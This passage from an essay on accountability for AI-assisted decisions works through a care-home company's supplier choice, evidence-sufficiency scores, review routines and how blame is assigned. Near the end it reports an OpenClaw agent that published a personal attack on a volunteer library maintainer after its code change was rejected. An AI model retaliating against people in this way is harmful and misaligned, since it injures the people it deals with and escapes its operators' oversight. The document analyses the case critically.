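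The rules on overrides could also encourage busy reviewers to accept the model's output. If an organisation classes a decision as the model's, reviewers have to give their name and a reason to change the output but not to accept it, so agreeing saves time. If the organisation classes the approval as a human decision, they have to give both either way. This is the better choice for anything that somebody is supposed to have reviewed.

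Even a full record does not explain why a language model's output favoured one bidder. Solozobov accepts this limit and says the record for such systems can show the inputs, the outputs and who authorised the use.

### Measuring whether the record is enough

The simplest measure of a record is the share of the required evidence it contains. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), which builds on Solozobov's work, calculates this share separately for each kind of evidence. An item counts only if the record contains it and ties it to the decision. As evidence of the context of a supplier decision, an organisation might require the documents, their versions, the instruction, the list of passages the model received and the list of exclusions. A record missing only the list of exclusions scores 4 out of 5, or 0.8.

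But the missing list may be the one that matters. *DEMM-Bench* (2026) tests tools that judge whether records are sufficient. A tool overclaims if it calls a record sufficient when even one required property is incomplete. By this strict standard, the record that scored 0.8 fails. That seems right for an audit, because four good entries can't make up for an unknown number of missing documents.

Another score is meant for systems that make many similar decisions whose results arrive late. A bank may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and meanwhile its evidence that the system works gets older. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

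- completeness (*C*), the share of recent decisions whose results the organisation knows;
- freshness (*F*), which falls as the latest known results get older;
- reliability (*R*), or how accurately the evidence describes what it is supposed to measure;
- representativeness (*P*), or how well it covers the cases the system now handles.

With his weights for fraud detection, the sufficiency score is

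*S* = *A* × (0.2*C* + 0.3*F* + 0.3*R* + 0.2*P*)

The factor *A* is 1 if completeness and reliability both reach the organisation's minimum. Otherwise it shrinks in proportion to the shortfall. A score of 0.8 or more counts as sufficient, and a score under 0.5 counts as too low.

Suppose a retailer uses AI for hundreds of small purchases and knows how 40 per cent of them turned out. Its four numbers are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, so the part in brackets comes to 0.72. If the minimum for completeness is 0.8, the retailer's 0.4 is half of what it needs, so *A* is 0.5 and the score falls to 0.36.

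Solozobov tested the score on about 590,000 transactions. After 60 days without new results, it had fallen to 0.418 although he had introduced no change in the data, so a low score doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. When he changed which transactions were fraudulent without changing how they looked, the score fell to 0.242, but the monitoring tools could not detect the change without the results. A company that chooses one caterer has only one result to wait for, so it would do better with the simple share.

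None of these measures shows that a decision was right. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) notes that a record can accurately show what a system received without showing what it should have received. The paper also rates how many of the six groups each type of system fills without extra logging. Systems of fixed rules fill five, mixtures of rules and machine learning fill three, machine learning with a human reviewer fills one, and networks of AI agents that delegate work to each other fill none.

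These are his own judgements, but they suggest limiting the model to extracting facts and proposing marks, and using a spreadsheet to apply weights that a person has chosen. People can then at least inspect the weighting.

### One supplier and sixty documents

A combined routine could work as follows for a fictional company that runs ten care homes. The company needs a supplier of prepared meals for three years, at about £1.5 million a year. The file on the three bidders has 60 documents: 3 bids, 9 price lists, 12 hygiene reports, 15 customer references, 6 sets of accounts and 15 emails from kitchen managers.

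Before anyone runs the model, the operations director writes down her criteria. She will reject any bidder with unsafe allergen controls. Price counts for 40 per cent, reliability for 35 and food quality for 25. She allows the model to extract facts, propose marks out of ten and list reservations, but not to choose the weights. She saves the note in the decision record, where its date shows that it came before the output.

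The purchasing officer stores the documents, the instruction, the model's version and its full output. He then compares the file with the list of documents that reached the model and finds that eight are missing from the list. Five are duplicate emails, two are expired price lists and one is a scanned hygiene report that the software could not read. He opens the scan and learns that bidder B delivered a meal with unlabelled sesame in March. Inspectors approved the bidder's new labelling in May.

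The spreadsheet produces this result:

| Bidder | Price (40%) | Reliability (35%) | Quality (25%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.30 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7.80 |
| C | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6.90 |

The officer attaches three numbered caveats to the table:

1. B's price holds only above 9,000 meals a week.
2. Inspectors have checked B's new labelling only once.
3. The references for A date from before a change of owner.

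The caveats stay with the table in every later draft, and anyone who wants to delete one has to record their name and a reason. The first caveat could change the result, because if orders fell below 9,000, B's mark for price would drop to 7 and its total to 7.00, which would put A first.

A kitchen manager who had no part in preparing the summary compares 10 of its 30 statements with the documents. If three of the 30 are wrong, he has a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one, but if only one is wrong, the chance is 33 per cent. So he also checks every statement that could change the winner, and reads two randomly chosen documents in full to look for omissions. For a contract of this size, the officer could also rerun the model without particular documents to see which ones change the marks.

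The kitchen manager knows that one of the ten homes may close, which is not in any of the documents. The company now orders 9,400 meals a week. If an average-sized home closed, it would order about 8,460, too few for B's discount.

The director reads the three bids before she looks at the marks, and then writes half a page without AI. In it she states her choice and main reason, names the documents she opened, responds to each caveat and says what would change her mind.

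### How long the routine takes

The following times are rough estimates.

| Step | Owner | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria and the permitted use of AI | Operations director | 30 |
| Store the documents, instruction and output | Purchasing officer | 30 |
| List the exclusions and open them | Purchasing officer | 40 |
| Write and maintain the list of caveats | Purchasing officer | 30 |
| Carry out the spot check | Kitchen manager | 75 |
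| Read the bids and write the reasons | Operations director | 75 |

The total is 280 minutes, or four hours and forty minutes, compared with ten hours for one person to read all 60 documents at ten minutes each. At £40 an hour, the routine costs about £190. If a bad choice would cost the company £50,000, the routine pays for itself if it prevents one bad choice in about 270 decisions.

Using the same routine for 500 small orders a year would take more than 2,300 hours, which is more than one full-time employee works, and would cost nearly a third of the price of a £600 order. The company could instead keep a brief record of each small order and put a random sample through the full routine. Hill makes a similar point about checking in general, arguing that an organisation that insisted on preserving every detail could never approve anything.

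### Testing the routine

Nguyen and colleagues offer a way to look for weaknesses in such an arrangement. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with people who work on AI to identify 20 conditions that can make accountability impossible, and wrote a question to detect each. Some conditions are structural, such as responsibility spread over many firms. Others come from the technology, which may be too opaque to understand or too fast to supervise. The rest concern people's behaviour, such as shifting the blame or putting profit first.

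The conditions also reinforce one another. When more firms contribute to a system, its outputs are harder to trace and each firm can more easily blame another. Commercial secrecy makes tracing even harder.

Here are seven of the questions in shortened form, with answers for the care-home company:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Is a specific person accountable? | Yes, for each step |
| Can anyone explain why the system produced its output? | The weighted totals, but not the marks |
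| Can people trace a bad outcome to a source or person? | Mostly, if the record is complete |
| Can people keep up with the system? | For one large contract, but not for 500 small ones |
| Can the responsible person intervene? | Only if the director is free to reject or postpone the choice |
| Will the arrangement survive changes of staff and software? | Only if somebody reassigns the steps and rechecks each new model |
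| Will it survive pressure to cut costs? | Unknown |

The routine deals best with the first and third questions. Nguyen and colleagues say the spread of responsibility within one organisation is a practical problem that existing measures, such as clear roles and tracking, can solve. A supplier's secrecy or a conflict between profit and accountability is harder to solve, because somebody would have to change the rules or incentives, and those who benefit from the current ones will resist. The care-home company, for example, can't make its AI supplier reveal how the model arrived at the marks.

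A few of the 20 questions, such as whether the system can understand or learn from consequences, will get a bad answer for any current AI system. These answers do no harm if the company never expects the model to be accountable for anything, so the number of bad answers is a poor measure of how serious a case is.

Knowing who is behind an output matters much more. Nguyen and colleagues applied the questions to OpenClaw, free software for running AI agents, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. After its proposed change to a widely used programming library was rejected, one OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains the library. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. Naming an owner for each step would at least help the care-home company avoid that uncertainty.

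### Signatures without thought

A company could record every step as complete without anyone having thought about it. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov concedes that records alone can't distinguish a substantive intervention from a ceremonial one. The time between the output and the approval gives some indication of whether the approver reviewed it. A director who approves a ten-page paper after 20 seconds has not read it, but one who takes 20 minutes may have been doing something else. A director could also ask a chatbot to write the half-page of reasons.

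Hill warns that executives can use a routine to justify a choice they have already made. Dated criteria make this harder but not impossible. If the director had weighted price below 30 per cent instead of at 40 and added the difference to reliability, A would have won. A director who already favoured B could have chosen 40 per cent so that B would win, and the record would show the figure and its date but not her motive.

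A five-minute conversation would be a better test than another form, because the director would find it hard to answer well without having thought about the decision. Before the company signs, a colleague could ask her to put the paper aside and give her main reason, the most serious caveat and the fact that would change her mind. Hill suggests a similar method to researchers for measuring what approvers know.

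### Blame and the approver

A signed record could make it easier to blame the wrong person. Walton argues that when nobody has made the underlying judgement, blame "runs downhill" to whoever approved the output, often someone junior and easy to replace. The organisation can then dismiss that person and give the same system to their successor. If bidder B delivers mislabelled food, the director could be blamed because their signature will be the easiest thing to find in the file.

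The record can also protect her. If the purchasing officer had left the scanned hygiene report off his list of exclusions, she could use the record to show that she had asked for a complete list and received a false one, rather than only say that she had trusted a colleague. This protection is fair only if the record also includes people above and outside the process, such as whoever bought the AI system or set the deadline. Hill holds that people should answer in proportion to their influence and control, and a forum can apply that principle only if it knows who had what influence.

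The director also needs the power to say no. If her board has already announced that B has won, her signature makes her responsible in name only, even if the record is good.

Punishment can make the record less complete. If the officer expects a reprimand for every document the software missed, he has a reason to keep his list short. Nguyen and colleagues, citing their earlier research, write that heavy sanctions can deter people from taking part in accountability, while rewards encourage it. The company might praise the officer for finding the unreadable scan and punish only people who conceal such problems.

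### Smaller and reversible commitments

Sometimes nobody can supply the missing grounds. The director does not know whether the home will close, and she cannot find out from the 60 documents. Hill argues that in such cases a smaller or more reversible commitment may be easier to defend than more documentation. She could sign with B for one year instead of three, or pay for the right to leave the contract early.

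Suppose the right to leave costs £15,000, and being tied to B after a closure would cost £90,000. The right is worth buying if the chance of closure is more than one in six. The director only needs to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure. She should also record a review date and the name of the reviewer, since a one-year contract that renews automatically gives little protection if nobody reviews it.

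This advice doesn't work for decisions that can't be tried out first. A company can't reliably test an acquisition by buying a tenth of a competitor, and the Home Office can't refuse somebody asylum on a trial basis. When a decision is large and hard to reverse, an approver who can't see the grounds for it has to postpone it or go back to the original evidence.

In the care-home example, the bidders, their customers and the kitchen managers supplied the evidence, and the software and the purchasing officer determined what reached the model. The director set the weights and signed, although the model proposed the marks that the spreadsheet weighted. The officer and the kitchen manager had the time, access and skill to check the summary, and the director could open any document herself. She would answer to the company's board for the choice and the weights, while the officer and the kitchen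 manager would answer for the exclusions and the spot check. Nobody outside the company would see the record unless a regulator, a court or a losing bidder obtained it.
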